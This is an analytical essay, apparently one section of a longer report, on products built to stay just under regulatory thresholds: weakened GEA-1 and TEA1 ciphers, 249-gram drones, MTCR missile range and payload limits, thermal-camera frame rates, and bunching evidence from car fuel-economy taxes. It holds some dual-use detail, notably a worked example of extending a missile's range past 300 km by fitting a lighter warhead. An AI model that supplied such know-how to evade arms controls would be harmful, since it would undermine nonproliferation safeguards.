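Administrators could recognize export-grade software by the key length in its settings, "40" or "512". Some telecommunications ciphers from the same period had no visible sign of their limited strength.

Engineers designed the cipher GEA-1 in the late 1990s for GPRS, which brought data to second-generation mobile phones from 2000. The cipher has a 64-bit key, but in 2021 Christof Beierle and colleagues showed that an attacker could break it with about as much work as a 40-bit search. GEA-1 loads its key into three registers, which together generate the stream of bits that encrypts the data. Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them but can start in only 2⁴⁰ combinations instead of 2⁶⁴. The researchers tried about a million random designs of the same type and found none with so large a loss, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The designers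 had to make the cipher exportable, and ETSI, the European standards body responsible, confirmed that export rules had limited its strength. The standard prohibited GEA-1 in 2013, but phones sold as late as 2018 still supported it.

The gap is larger in TEA1, a cipher for TETRA, the radio system that police forces, emergency services and infrastructure operators use in many countries. Its designers intended it for wider export than the versions for European public safety users. TEA1 takes an 80-bit key, but in 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue reported that one step in the cipher reduces this to 32 bits. That cuts the search by a factor of 2⁴⁸, or 281 trillion. At the speed of his search, Goldberg's workstations of 1997 could have tried every key in under three minutes. Midnight Blue's researchers needed less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. ETSI again pointed to the export controls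 of the 1990s.

After those findings, ETSI advised TEA1 users to add a separate layer of end-to-end encryption. In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported that one such product offered a variant of AES that reduced its nominal 128-bit key to 56 bits before using it. Other variants do not have this weakness, and the end-to-end layer is not part of ETSI's own standard. But an operator who followed ETSI's advice and chose the weakened variant got a 56-bit key, the length that the government freed for export in 1998.

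Nvidia lowered the real performance of its chips to match a published limit. The TEA1 and GEA-1 designers lowered the real strength of their ciphers but stated a higher one. Export officials could be satisfied with the real strength, while customers saw only the stated figure. Both ciphers were secret, so outsiders could not check them, and TEA1's weakness took more than 25 years to become public.

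A simple product test would not have found the weakness in GEA-1 either. For the 1992 fast track, the State Department sent each firm a sample text and a key, then checked that the firm's program encrypted the text correctly. A correct implementation of GEA-1 passes that kind of test with its full 64-bit key, because the weakness is in the specification.

The test also did not check how a program picks its own keys, since the State Department supplied the key. In autumn 1995, Goldberg and a fellow student, David Wagner, reverse-engineered Netscape's browser and found that it generated its secret keys from little more than the time of day and a couple of process numbers. An attacker could guess those values far faster than the key length suggested, and the flaw affected the 128-bit domestic edition as well as the 40-bit one.

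## Limiting weight, range and payload: drones and missiles

An American committee worked out the 250-gram limit on small drones in a few weeks for a narrow purpose, and other regulators copied it for different ones. Weight seems a better basis for a threshold than most, because it is easy to check with a kitchen scale and directly affects one of the hazards, how hard a drone hits when it falls. But manufacturers then fitted so much into 249 grams that Britain has lowered part of its limit to 100 grams, and the EU plans to follow.

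### Where 250 grams came from

In October 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a task force to recommend which small drones owners should have to register. Its 25 members included drone makers, pilots' associations and retailers such as Walmart. They met for three days in early November and reported on 21 November. According to the FAA's *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015), they considered speed, flight time, cameras and other properties, and chose weight partly because owners would find it easy to understand and apply.

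The task force based the limit on the injury a falling drone could do to someone on the ground. A research report had put the chance of death at 30 per cent when an object with 80 joules of energy strikes a person's head. That estimate came from a British defence study of debris from accidental explosions. The task force then had to find the weight at which a falling drone carries 80 joules.

In a vacuum, anything dropped from 500 feet lands at 54.6 metres per second. In air, a drone speeds up only until the drag on it equals its weight, and then falls at a constant speed:

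m × g = ½ × ρ × S × C × V²

Here m is the drone's mass in kilograms, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81) and V is the falling speed. The task force set the density of air, ρ, at 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. It assumed a drone of 10 by 20 centimetres, so S, the area facing the airflow, was 0.02 square metres. It used 0.3 for C, the drag coefficient, which depends on shape.

With these inputs, a 250-gram drone falls at 25.8 metres per second and carries 83 joules (half its mass times the square of its speed). A 245-gram drone would carry 80 joules, so 250 is a fair rounding. The task force gave the speed of the 250-gram drone as 25 metres per second, which works out at 78 joules.

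A heavier drone of the same size also falls faster, so its energy rises with the square of its weight:

| Weight | Falling speed (m/s) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 16.3 | 13 |
| 199 g | 23.0 | 53 |
| 249 g | 25.8 | 83 |
| 500 g | 36.5 | 334 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are questionable. A drag coefficient of 0.3 suits a smooth, rounded object better than a drone with four arms and four propellers. With a coefficient of 1, roughly that of a cube, a drone would have to weigh about 450 grams to reach 80 joules of kinetic energy.

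The task force also estimated how often such a drone would kill someone. It assumed one failure per 100 flight hours, a densely populated city with 0.0039 people per square metre, and a fifth of those people outdoors:

(0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3) ÷ 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour

That is about one death in 20 million hours. The task force compared it with the accepted risk for airlines, about 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the actual risk for general aviation (mostly private flying), 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The risk from a 250-gram drone is about 50 times the airline figure and a thousandth of the general aviation figure. Even if every hit on a person were fatal, it would still be about 300 times lower than the risk from general aviation. The benchmarks therefore can't explain why the limit is 250 grams rather than 150 or 600. It comes almost entirely from the 80-joule rule and the assumed shape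 of the drone.

The members knew the calculation was rough. Some thought the limit would cover toys, while others wanted no exemption at all. Several pointed out that other countries had set or were considering limits of 1 or 2 kilograms. The calculation also left out collisions with aircraft, because the task force had no data on them.

### How the number spread

The task force agreed on 250 grams "for registration purposes only". It asked the FAA not to use the number to restrict operations or categorize drones unless safety concerns required it. Less than five months later, a second FAA committee proposed four categories based on the risk to people below, and put drones of 250 grams or less in the lowest, according to the law notice *Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released* (2016).

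The 250-gram figure soon appeared abroad. Stockwell and Schulman (2016), in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category*, found it in a draft from the European regulator and in press reports about Russian rules and planned Canadian ones. They believed that no aviation rule had used the figure before the American one, and that foreign regulators had mistaken a hurried compromise for a finding about safety.

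Both authors worked for DJI, a Chinese company that had sat on the task force. DJI dominates the consumer drone market, so they had an interest in a higher limit. They argued for about 2 kilograms, saying that the injury estimates were far too pessimistic and that a drone's risk depends mostly on the pilot's skill and the number of people below. They also noted that small drones had flown tens of millions of hours by late 2016 without a reported death. That record was too short to show whether 250 grams or 2 kilograms was the better limit. At the task force's own rate, 40 million hours would produce only two deaths, and most flights probably took place over fewer people than the task force assumed.

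The copying was careless, but the number suits some of its later uses better than its original use in registration. The task force calculated the harm a falling drone would do to a person, which is relevant to a rule about flying over people. Registration helps the authorities trace a drone's owner, and they may want to do that as much for a light drone as for a heavy one.

### Building to 249 grams, and to 199

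DJI released the Mavic Mini in 2019 at 249 grams. To reach that weight, it left out the forward and rear obstacle sensors that it had fitted to the 430-gram Mavic Air the year before. The Mavic Mini had only downward sensors, which helped it hover and land.

Japan then exempted aircraft under 200 grams from most of its aviation law, and DJI made a separate version for that market. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that a smaller battery brought this version down to 199 grams and that a DJI representative confirmed the purpose. The battery had less than half the capacity of the standard one, but the stated flight time fell only from 30 minutes to 18, because a lighter drone needs less power to hover. In June 2022 Japan lowered its limit to 100 grams, and owners who had accepted shorter flights in return for the exemption lost it. Nvidia similarly lost the benefit of the H20's design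 when BIS sent its letter.

Even without obstacle sensors, the Mavic Mini was probably safer than the heavier Mavic Air for a person underneath. The sensors can stop a drone from hitting a tree or a wall, but not from falling when a motor or battery fails, which is the accident the task force had in mind. By the task force's formula, a 430-gram drone the size of the Mavic Mini would land with about three times the Mini's energy. The Mavic Air was larger and would fall somewhat more slowly for its weight, but the difference would still be considerable. The smaller Japanese battery reduced the Mini's energy by another third.

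DJI later added more sensors to the Mini at almost the same weight as the original. The Mini 4 Pro of 2023 detects obstacles in all directions, and the Mini 5 Pro of 2025 adds a laser rangefinder and a much larger camera sensor. A fixed weight limit therefore exempts increasingly capable drones over time, whereas a fixed performance threshold for chips restricts more products as chips improve.

### 249.9 grams, give or take 4

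DJI lists the Mini 5 Pro at 249.9 grams, with a tolerance of 4 grams either way, so a drone within specification can weigh from 245.9 to 253.9 grams. If the weights are spread evenly around the listed figure, nearly half of the drones weigh 250 grams or more. To keep every drone below the 250-gram limit, DJI would have had to aim for just under 246 grams and give up about 4 grams of battery or camera.

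The American limit is slightly stricter because the FAA set it at 0.55 pounds, or 249.5 grams. A Mini 5 Pro at DJI's stated weight exceeds it.

American drone law is based on the aircraft's weight at take-off, including everything attached to it, so the owner bears the risk of exceeding the 250-gram limit. A hobbyist whose drone weighs 252 grams has to register it and make sure it broadcasts its identity. Adding propeller guards or a sticker to a drone that left the factory at 249 grams can trigger the same requirements. This problem doesn't arise with chips, because BIS took the highest figure in the manufacturer's brochure.

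Regulators can shift this risk to the manufacturer by certifying the model. In Europe, DJI sells the Mini 5 Pro with a C0 mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the drone meets the standards for the lightest class. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally* allows a pilot to fly over people if the drone weighs less than 250 grams or carries one of several class marks, including C0 until the end of 2027. The owner of a 252-gram drone can therefore rely on the manufacturer's declaration if the drone has that mark, but must otherwise keep it at least 50 metres from people who are not involved in the flight.

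Another safety rule may push some British owners' drones over the 250-gram limit. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025) proposed that from 2028 older camera drones of 100 grams or more must broadcast their identity and location, a function called Remote ID. If a drone can't do this, its operator would have to attach a module, which counts toward the drone's weight. The operator of a 249-gram drone with a 10-gram module could no longer fly it over people.

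### From injury to security: the 100-gram limits

The Authority argued for a lower limit mainly because of what manufacturers had built under the old one. It wrote that 250 grams "may have been appropriate in the past" but that many highly capable drones now weigh less and can pose safety and security risks. It also cited a survey in which only 21 per cent of drone users could name the 400-foot height limit without prompting.

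Under British rules that took effect on 1 January 2026, anyone who flies a drone of 100 grams or more outdoors must pass a free online theory test to get a Flyer ID. The person responsible for the drone must register for an Operator ID if it weighs at least 250 grams, or at least 100 grams and has a camera. Of the people who gave a view in the consultation, 70 per cent had opposed extending the test to lighter drones. Most of the online responses came from model aircraft flyers, who were much more hostile than other respondents, but fewer than half of the others were in favour.

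In February 2026 the European Commission proposed a similar change in its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), which would extend registration and identification to all drones above 100 grams. The Commission argues that unregistered drones increase the risk of misuse, that people can easily fly even basic shop-bought models over strategic sites, and that states can plausibly deny responsibility for such flights. TRT World (2026) reported that the plan followed a series of unexplained drone sightings, including some that had closed airports and others near military bases and nuclear sites.

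The European regulator put this into draft rules in June. According to DroneXL, pilots of camera drones between 100 and 250 grams would have to take an online course. Any drone with Remote ID would be unable to take off until its owner had entered a valid registration number. The first changes could apply from mid-2028, but the whole framework would not apply before 2031.

DroneXL objects that a hostile state's operators won't register, and that many of the sightings turned out to be planes or stars. Registration alone would indeed do little against a saboteur. Britain's more modest case for Remote ID is that it helps the police tell lawful flyers from others. If nearly every legal drone broadcasts its identity, one that broadcasts nothing stands out. This works only if receivers are close enough to pick up the signal, and the Authority concedes that direct broadcasts have a fairly short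 range.

Weight predicts these security hazards much less well than it predicts injury. A drone that photographs a naval base is no less of a problem at 240 grams than at 260. Britain's camera condition tracks the hazard more closely, and it is hard to design around because few people would buy the drone without the camera. Britain has kept the 250-gram limit for flying over people, where the energy of a falling drone matters, and uses a 100-gram limit for testing and identification.

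Manufacturers could still aim for the new limit. The Tello, a small camera drone on sale since 2018, weighs 80 grams. It flies for about 13 minutes and takes fairly poor video, but the first Mavic Mini was also weak compared with its successors.

### Trading payload for range

Limits on missiles are based on range and payload. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which began in 1987, is a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries, including most major missile makers. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* describes the regime's aim as limiting the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

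The Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest controls, for Category I, cover any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to these exports. Complete systems that can fly 300 kilometres but can't carry 500 kilograms that far are in Category II, where members have more freedom to approve a sale.

As with BIS's 2022 chip rule, a maker can escape the strictest control by reducing either range or payload. An added complication with missiles is that the user can trade payload for range. The fuel has to accelerate the warhead along with the rest of the missile, so with a lighter warhead, the same fuel produces a higher speed and the missile flies further.

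A missile might weigh 700 kilograms empty and carry 1,840 kilograms of fuel and a 1,000-kilogram warhead. Its final speed is the exhaust speed, here 2,300 metres per second, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting weight to its weight after the fuel is gone. Without air resistance, and over a distance short enough to ignore the curve of the Earth, its maximum range in metres is the square of that speed divided by 9.81.

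| Warhead | Weight before and after burning fuel (kg) | Final speed (m/s) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 3,540 and 1,700 | 1,687 | 290 km |
| 500 kg | 3,040 and 1,200 | 2,138 | 466 km |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this missile's range as 290 kilometres with its standard warhead. The buyer could extend that range well beyond 300 kilometres by fitting a smaller warhead.

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) tells governments to take the trade-off between range and payload into account. It defines range as the greatest distance the design can fly with full tanks on the best trajectory, regardless of operating restrictions or the reach of a data link. For an unmanned aircraft, it counts the one-way distance, because an attacker doesn't need the aircraft to return. Payload includes fuses, removable supports and countermeasures as well as the explosive.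 A seller therefore can't reduce a missile's official range with a software setting, or its official payload by counting only the explosive.

The United States and China argued over this point in the early 1990s. China's M-11 missile had a published range of just under 300 kilometres with a warhead of about 800 kilograms, so it could fly further with a 500-kilogram one. In 1994 China agreed not to export surface-to-surface missiles "inherently capable" of reaching 300 kilometres with 500 kilograms, whatever warhead it sold with them.

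### Missiles and drones just under the line

Russia lists the export version of its Iskander missile, the Iskander-E, with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, just under both limits. Russia's own forces have a version with a range of up to about 500 kilometres. China's Wing Loong II, a large armed drone, can fly far more than 300 kilometres, but its maker lists a payload of 480 kilograms. China is not a member of the regime, and the figure alone doesn't show that the drone's designers had the limit in mind.

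The best-known case is the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, with a stated range of 290 kilometres. Its warhead weighs 200 to 300 kilograms, far below the 500-kilogram line, so a longer-range version would normally have been in Category II. Russia, which belonged to the regime when India did not, would have had to review the transfer but would not have faced the presumption of denial that applies to Category I. Staying at 290 kilometres kept the complete missile out of Category II as well. The usual explanation for the limit, that Russia could not help a non-member build a missile with a longer range, is therefore only partly right.

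India joined the regime in June 2016, and in March 2017 it tested a BrahMos with a range of more than 400 kilometres. Nine months is a short time to redesign a supersonic missile, so the engineers probably already knew how to extend its range. If only its settings kept the earlier missile from flying further than 290 kilometres, the longer range was the one to compare with the limit. The Philippines, which is outside the regime, ordered the 290-kilometre version in 2022.

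### Reclassifying large drones by speed

The regime's founders were worried about missiles, but their definition also covers large reusable drones. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms and fly well over 1,000 kilometres, so it belongs in Category I with ballistic missiles. The regime does not cover crewed fighters, even those that carry several times as much.

The United States tried to change this by adding speed as a third control parameter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, the United States circulated a paper in 2017 and made a proposal in March 2018 to move drones below a certain maximum speed into Category II. The proposal included a method for determining a drone's speed, which the regime had never needed before. It also defined cruise missiles and excluded them from the change.

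The regime works by consensus, and the other members did not agree, so the United States adopted the change on its own in July 2020. The US government would treat a drone slower than 800 kilometres per hour as a Category II item even if it met the conditions for both range and payload. Ford (2020), then the assistant secretary of state responsible for the policy, presented the change in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as a new national way of applying the presumption of denial to a subcategory of drones.

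A Reaper flies at up to about 480 kilometres per hour and the larger Global Hawk at about 630, while a Tomahawk cruise missile flies at almost 900. The new limit therefore falls between the speeds of the drones that American firms wanted to sell and those of the missiles that the government still wanted to restrict. Without the exclusion of cruise missiles, a designer could slow one to 790 kilometres per hour and move it into the looser category.

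A drone's speed has some effect on how dangerous it is, because air defences can shoot down a slow one more easily. A slow drone is therefore a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon to a well-defended city, but it would be much more useful against a neighbour with weak defences. It can still carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, the ability that the regime was set up to control. BIS's redefinitions of 2023 and 2024 had closed gaps that designers could use or were already using, whereas the speed limit opened a gap for existing products. The Reaper's maker could use it without changing the aircraft.

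## Recognising a product designed to the line and measuring what it keeps

An official who suspects that a product was built to a threshold needs to find out whether the maker intended to stay just below it and whether the product still poses the hazard. Answering one question does not answer the other. DJI plainly designed the Mavic Mini to weigh 249 grams, yet the drone is probably less dangerous to people below than the heavier model before it. Nvidia just as plainly designed the A800 to fall below a threshold, but the chip kept most of the capability that worried the US government.

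### Five questions about a single product

Data sheets and a sample of the product are usually enough to answer these.

1. Does the maker sell an unrestricted sibling? Look for the same chip, body or engine on sale where the rule does not apply. The H20 uses the H100's die, and DJI's 199-gram drone for Japan had a 249-gram twin elsewhere. A product designed from scratch may have no sibling, so a "no" proves little.
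2. Which specifications changed, and were they only the controlled ones? A cheaper model normally loses several features together. The A800 lost link speed, which BIS controlled, and kept its processing speed. With the H20, Nvidia cut the controlled property by 85 per cent and improved the memory, which BIS did not control.
3. How small is the margin below the line? Count everything that the rule counts. The A800's NVLink connection is 33 per cent below the 600 GB/s threshold, but the connection to the host computer counted too. That adds about 64 GB/s and shrinks the margin to 23 per cent.
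4. Can the buyer undo the cut with software, a setting or a spare part? For the Japanese drone, an inspector would want to know whether the standard battery fits.
5. Can the buyer combine several units to restore what the maker removed?

Regulators can write the fourth question into the rule. The camera entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) classifies modular high-speed cameras by their maximum performance with any plug-in the manufacturer offers. It exempts some thermal cameras made for cars, but only if a built-in mechanism disables the camera when someone removes it from the car.

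For slow thermal cameras, BIS relies on a licence requirement for frame-rate software rather than requiring a lock inside the camera. *Revisions to License Requirements and License Exception Eligibility* (2009), published in the Federal Register, explains that buyers could use such software on cameras already exported. The licence requirement is weaker protection than a lock because a programmer abroad may be able to write the software without importing anything.

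Sallee and Slemrod describe a car feature that forces a manual gearbox from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Drivers widely believe that carmakers install it to reduce the US Gas Guzzler Tax, and other firms sell kits that are supposed to disable it. If the kits work, the car's real fuel economy is worse than its official rating.

The answer to the fifth question depends on whether the hazard adds up across units. Seven H20s match the processing speed of one H100, and a developer who was going to link thousands of chips anyway can link more of them, using more money and electricity. The hazard from drones doesn't add up in this way, because two 249-gram drones are very unlikely to hit the same person. Even together, they carry 166 joules when they land by the American task force's formula, half as much as one 500-gram drone.

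### Why the margin misleads

The third question is the easiest to answer, but its importance is also the easiest to overestimate. The table lists each product's margin below the threshold alongside the share of the original product's performance, or hazard, that it keeps.

| Product | Value and threshold | Margin | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 400 GB/s of NVLink; 600 GB/s | 33% | Training: 86 to 100% of the A100, in the example below |
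| H20 | TPP of 2,368; 2,400 | 1.3% | Training: about 15% of the H100. Running a model for one user: about 119% |
| Mavic Mini | 249 g; 250 g | 0.4% | Energy on landing: roughly a third of the Mavic Air's |

The A800 has by far the widest margin, yet it kept the most of what concerned regulators. Ranking the products by margin alone would make the drone the greatest concern and the A800 the least, which is nearly the reverse of their ranking by the hazards regulators had in mind.

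The margin is the distance from the product up to the line. It does not measure how far the maker had to reduce the product's performance to get there, or whether the controlled property has much to do with the hazard. The A100 was only about 11 per cent over the link-speed threshold, counting its connection to the host computer, so a small cut would have freed it from the control. But Nvidia had to cut the H100's total processing performance from about 15,800 to 2,368.

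A better measure is retained performance on the task that the rule is about:

retained performance = time the original needs ÷ time the altered product needs

The earlier training step, assumed here to run on A100s, takes 10 seconds of arithmetic and then 5 seconds of data exchange. On A800s, whose links are a third slower, the exchange takes 7.5 seconds, so the step takes 17.5 seconds instead of 15. The A800 therefore keeps 86 per cent of the A100's speed on this step (15 ÷ 17.5). If the developer can run the exchange during the arithmetic, as DeepSeek largely did on its H800s, the A800 keeps all of the A100's speed.

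The H20 retains 15 per cent or 119 per cent, depending on the task. An official should therefore choose the task before looking at the product, because a maker and a critic will each pick the one that suits them. The test should also allow for what a determined buyer can do. A benchmark run with ordinary software on the day the H800 came out would have overstated how much the slower links would hamper DeepSeek.

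A tiny margin is still decent evidence that the maker knew about the line, but a wide one does not show that the maker was unaware of it. Sometimes the margin simply results from a convenient design choice. The Department of Energy lists a FLIR security camera that runs at either 25 or 8.3 frames per second. Since 8.3 is a third of 25, the slow setting probably just shows every third frame. That setting is 8 per cent below the limit of 9 frames per second, but I doubt anyone at FLIR chose that margin deliberately.

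### Thermal cameras at 9 frames per second

Thermal cameras are a case where the cut may do what the regulator wanted. The American entry covers cameras with the common uncooled type of heat sensor but exempts any with a maximum rate of 9 frames per second or less. When BIS revised the controls in 2009, it explained in the Federal Register that a higher frame rate generally captures more detail about the path of a moving object. How much detail a slow camera loses depends on how fast the object moves:

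| Target | Movement between frames at 30 per second | At 9 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking at 5 km/h | 5 cm | 15 cm |
| Car at 100 km/h | 0.9 m | 3.1 m |
| Jet at 900 km/h | 8 m | 28 m |

Under the limit, a system that has to follow a jet or steer something into a moving car gets less than a third as many target positions, while a building inspector looking for heat leaks loses almost nothing. The limit therefore mainly restricts military uses that involve fast movement and has little effect on ordinary civilian ones, as a good control parameter should.

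The frame-rate limit does much less to restrict surveillance, because a slow camera can easily follow a person on foot. The exemption also places no limit on resolution. Elsewhere in the same entry, BIS applies stricter licensing to cameras with more than 111,000 sensor elements. A camera with 640 by 512 elements has nearly three times that many, yet it still qualifies for the exemption if it runs at 9 frames per second.

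The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has always treated slow cameras as a potential risk in some buyers' hands. In 2009 it added them to the list of goods that need a licence for certain military uses in China. By 2024 it was confident enough to drop the licence requirement for military users in a group of close allies. It reported that it had approved thousands of applications to send thermal cameras and related equipment to those countries and denied none, and that factories outside the United States, including in China, now made such products widely. That record is reassuring about allies, but it doesn't show what a hostile army could do with a slow camera.

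### Bunching across a whole market

If enough products are on sale, an official can look for bunching without examining any of them individually. Kleven (2016) recounts in *Bunching* how economists developed this approach to study taxes and later applied it to other fields.

It is hard to know how many products would fall near the threshold without the rule. The usual method is to sort the products into narrow bins, set aside the bins near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve through the rest. The curve then gives an expected count for the bins left out.

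Suppose a licence requirement begins at 100 scans per second, and an official counts the scanner models on the market, grouping them into bins by speed. Away from the threshold, each bin holds four fewer models than the one before, so the official extends that trend across the bins near the threshold.

| Scans per second | Expected models | Observed models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–89 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
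| 90–99 | 38 | 70 | +32 |
| 100–109 | 34 | 12 | −22 |
| 110–119 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| 120–129 | 26 | 26 | 0 |

There are 32 extra models just below the threshold and 32 missing above it, so makers probably slowed half of the 64 models that would otherwise have run at 100 to 119 scans per second. Real counts vary randomly around the curve, so researchers also have to work out how often chance would produce such a gap.

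### American fuel economy and Japanese car weights

The Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps, from $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon to $5,400 on one rated at 14.4, for example. From 1991 every step came at a rating ending in .5, so Sallee and Slemrod compared the last digits of 1,221 taxed models from 1991 to 2009. They found 150 models ending in .5, just on the lower-tax side of a step, and 99 ending in .4. If the two endings were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about 7 times in 10,000.

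The effect is clear but modest. An even split would have put about 125 models on each side, so it is as if carmakers had improved one in five of the cars that were about to miss a step just enough to reach it. The response was stronger at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax ends. Based on the distribution of the rest of the market, 57 per cent of the cars within one mile per gallon of that line would have been above it, but 82 per cent were.

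Sallee and Slemrod then looked for the same pattern where the tax gave no reason to expect it. Neither cars too efficient to owe the tax nor light trucks, which are exempt, clustered at .5. A quirk of engineering or of the test is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

Carmakers can react quickly to new thresholds, as a Canadian scheme showed. In March 2007 Canada announced rebates for efficient vehicles and a tax on inefficient ones, apparently to the industry's surprise. The 2007 models were already in production, but carmakers had a few months to adjust the 2008 ones. Sallee and Slemrod looked at models that had narrowly missed a better bracket in 2007 and whose fuel-consumption rating then changed. Of these, 26 ended up within 0.2 litres per 100 kilometres of the threshold on the better side, and only 3 ended up that close on the worse side. Carmakers can make changes that small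 without a new engine, by using lighter parts, different tyres or lower-friction lubricants, or by fitting a panel under the car.

In Japan, the government set easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, in steps, so a carmaker could gain by adding enough weight to reach the next step. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, sorted the models on sale from 2001 to 2008 into 10-kilogram bins. At 1,520 kilograms, where the target fell from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre, they counted 285 more models than their curve predicted, or 3.75 times the expected number.

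Ito and Sallee estimated that carmakers had made about 10 per cent of models heavier to reach a line, by 110 kilograms on average. The data show no obvious gap below each line to indicate where the extra cars came from, so Ito and Sallee assumed that no car had moved up by more than one step. If some had, the average would be too low.

The best evidence came in 2009, when the government moved the lines and the clusters moved with them. At 1,540 kilograms, one of the new lines, there were 2.7 times the expected number of models. The extra weight also did harm, since heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. In a rough calculation, Ito and Sallee estimate that the extra weight causes about 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

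### When the evidence runs out

These methods need many products, and export controls often concern very few. If five chips sit close to a threshold, chance alone would put at least four of them below the threshold about 19 per cent of the time, so finding four there is only weak evidence of design. Statisticians are still working on the problem. The simulations in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) include cases with an expected 25, 2 or 0.2 bunchers in a sample of thousands. For AI chips, the five questions about a single product are more useful than a histogram.

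Products also cluster at particular values for reasons unrelated to regulation. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found many wages at round numbers in official pay records. If a regulator sets a threshold at a round number, such as 250 grams, some products may be there that would have been there anyway.

One way to tell a response to the rule from a preference for round numbers is to check whether the cluster moves when the threshold does. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public contracts in Colombia, uses the fact that the value above which a contract must go to open tender differs between public bodies and changes every January. Round millions of pesos don't change, so a cluster that follows the threshold each year is a response to the rule.

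Even a clear cluster does not by itself show how much performance makers would give up to avoid a licence. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) shows the same problem with taxes, where the amount of bunching alone does not reveal how strongly people respond. Without the licence rule, far more scanner models might have run at 101 or 102 scans per second than the official's straight line suggests. Makers willing to give up only a scan or two per second could then account for the whole cluster, and the official would badly overestimate how far they would go.

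A maker can also avoid a threshold by switching to a type of product that is regulated more leniently. When the Gas Guzzler Tax was extended to cars rated above 20 miles per gallon in 1985, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 fell sharply, and the share of light trucks in the same range jumped. A chart of cars alone would show the fall but not the rise in light trucks. Sallee and Slemrod also mention Chile, which taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and where panel trucks with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon appeared.

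Intent is often hidden as well. Sallee and Slemrod found carmakers reluctant to discuss whether they adjust ratings to the tax, and relied partly on conversations with people who had worked for them. Nvidia and FLIR were unusually open about their intent. But knowing the intent adds little when judging the hazard, because a chip that happens to fall just below a threshold is as useful to its buyer as one designed to, and the same test of retained performance applies to both. Intent matters more for predicting what a maker will do next, because one that has redesigned a product to get under a threshold will probably do it again when the threshold moves.

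## Choosing a response to products designed to the line

A regulator who finds a sub-threshold product can respond in at least nine ways, from leaving the rule alone to abolishing it. The test of retained performance shows whether the product still poses the hazard. The best response depends on how the maker kept that performance, how fast the product is selling, and how many harmless products a tighter rule would cover.

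### Changing the rule or leaving it alone

Accepting the product is reasonable when the redesign has removed most of the hazard, as the limit of 9 frames per second on thermal cameras does for fast-moving targets. Acceptance takes no time and adds no burden for anyone. But makers will keep improving whatever the rule doesn't measure, as DJI did with its 249-gram drones, so the regulator should test each later model too.

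Moving the line works if the measured property tracks the hazard and only the number is too lenient. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023) compares the 2023 Dutch and American limits on lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. Both limits are based on how precisely a machine positions the silicon wafer. The Dutch government required a licence for machines with an error of 1.5 nanometres or less, so a machine rated at 1.6 by its Dutch maker, ASML, was not covered. The United States extended its own limit to 2.4 nanometres, which covered that machine but left out an older one rated at 2.5. ASML had released both machines years earlier, so it can't have designed them to either limit. But some product is likely to fall just outside any limit a government sets.

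A regulator can usually change a threshold's number faster than what the threshold measures, because a new number needs no new definitions. But the new number may also cover products that do harmless work. Factories also use these chipmaking machines for ordinary chips, for example, so the United States restricted them only for factories making advanced ones. Firms redesign their products to fit the new number if they can. Otherwise they lose the product or its advantage, as happened to DJI's 199-gram drone in Japan, which lost its advantage.

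If a maker has kept the dangerous performance through a property the rule ignores, lowering the threshold does little good, and the regulator has to change or add a measure. This takes longer than lowering a threshold because officials have to define the measure so that every exporter calculates it the same way. BIS worked out the 2023 formula for total processing performance (TPP) with a technical advisory committee. New measures also catch products nobody had in mind. By Goujon and Kleinhans's figures, the density test put Google's TPUv4 in the top tier, although its TPP of 4,400 was below the main limit. Makers then look for another property the rule doesn't measure, which for the H20 was memory bandwidth.

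A middle tier that requires sellers to give notice before a sale suits a regulator who can't yet tell which products near the line matter. The 2023 version gave officials 25 days to object. Its main mistake was covering gaming cards, but sellers could still sell them after filing paperwork and waiting a short time. The tier's lower edge is also a threshold, though, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under it.

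### Acting on a firm, a buyer or a total

An is-informed letter is the fastest restriction, so it suits a product about to ship in large numbers. The H20 letter took effect long before BIS could have rewritten the rule. A letter affects few parties besides its target, but it can be unfair to the firm that receives it, because a rival with a similar chip can keep selling until it gets a letter too. The firm can cancel the product, redesign it to meet the limits in the letter, or lobby for a reversal, and Nvidia did all three in 2025.

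Regulators can instead control the end use, which makes sense when only a few buyers pose a risk, such as foreign armies buying slow thermal cameras. But sellers then have to know what their customers are doing. Cautious sellers may turn away legitimate customers whose ownership they can't trace, and determined buyers can use front companies or split their orders. The rule on rented chips relies on this approach. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that firms with pending or continuing sales got 90 days to obtain licences.

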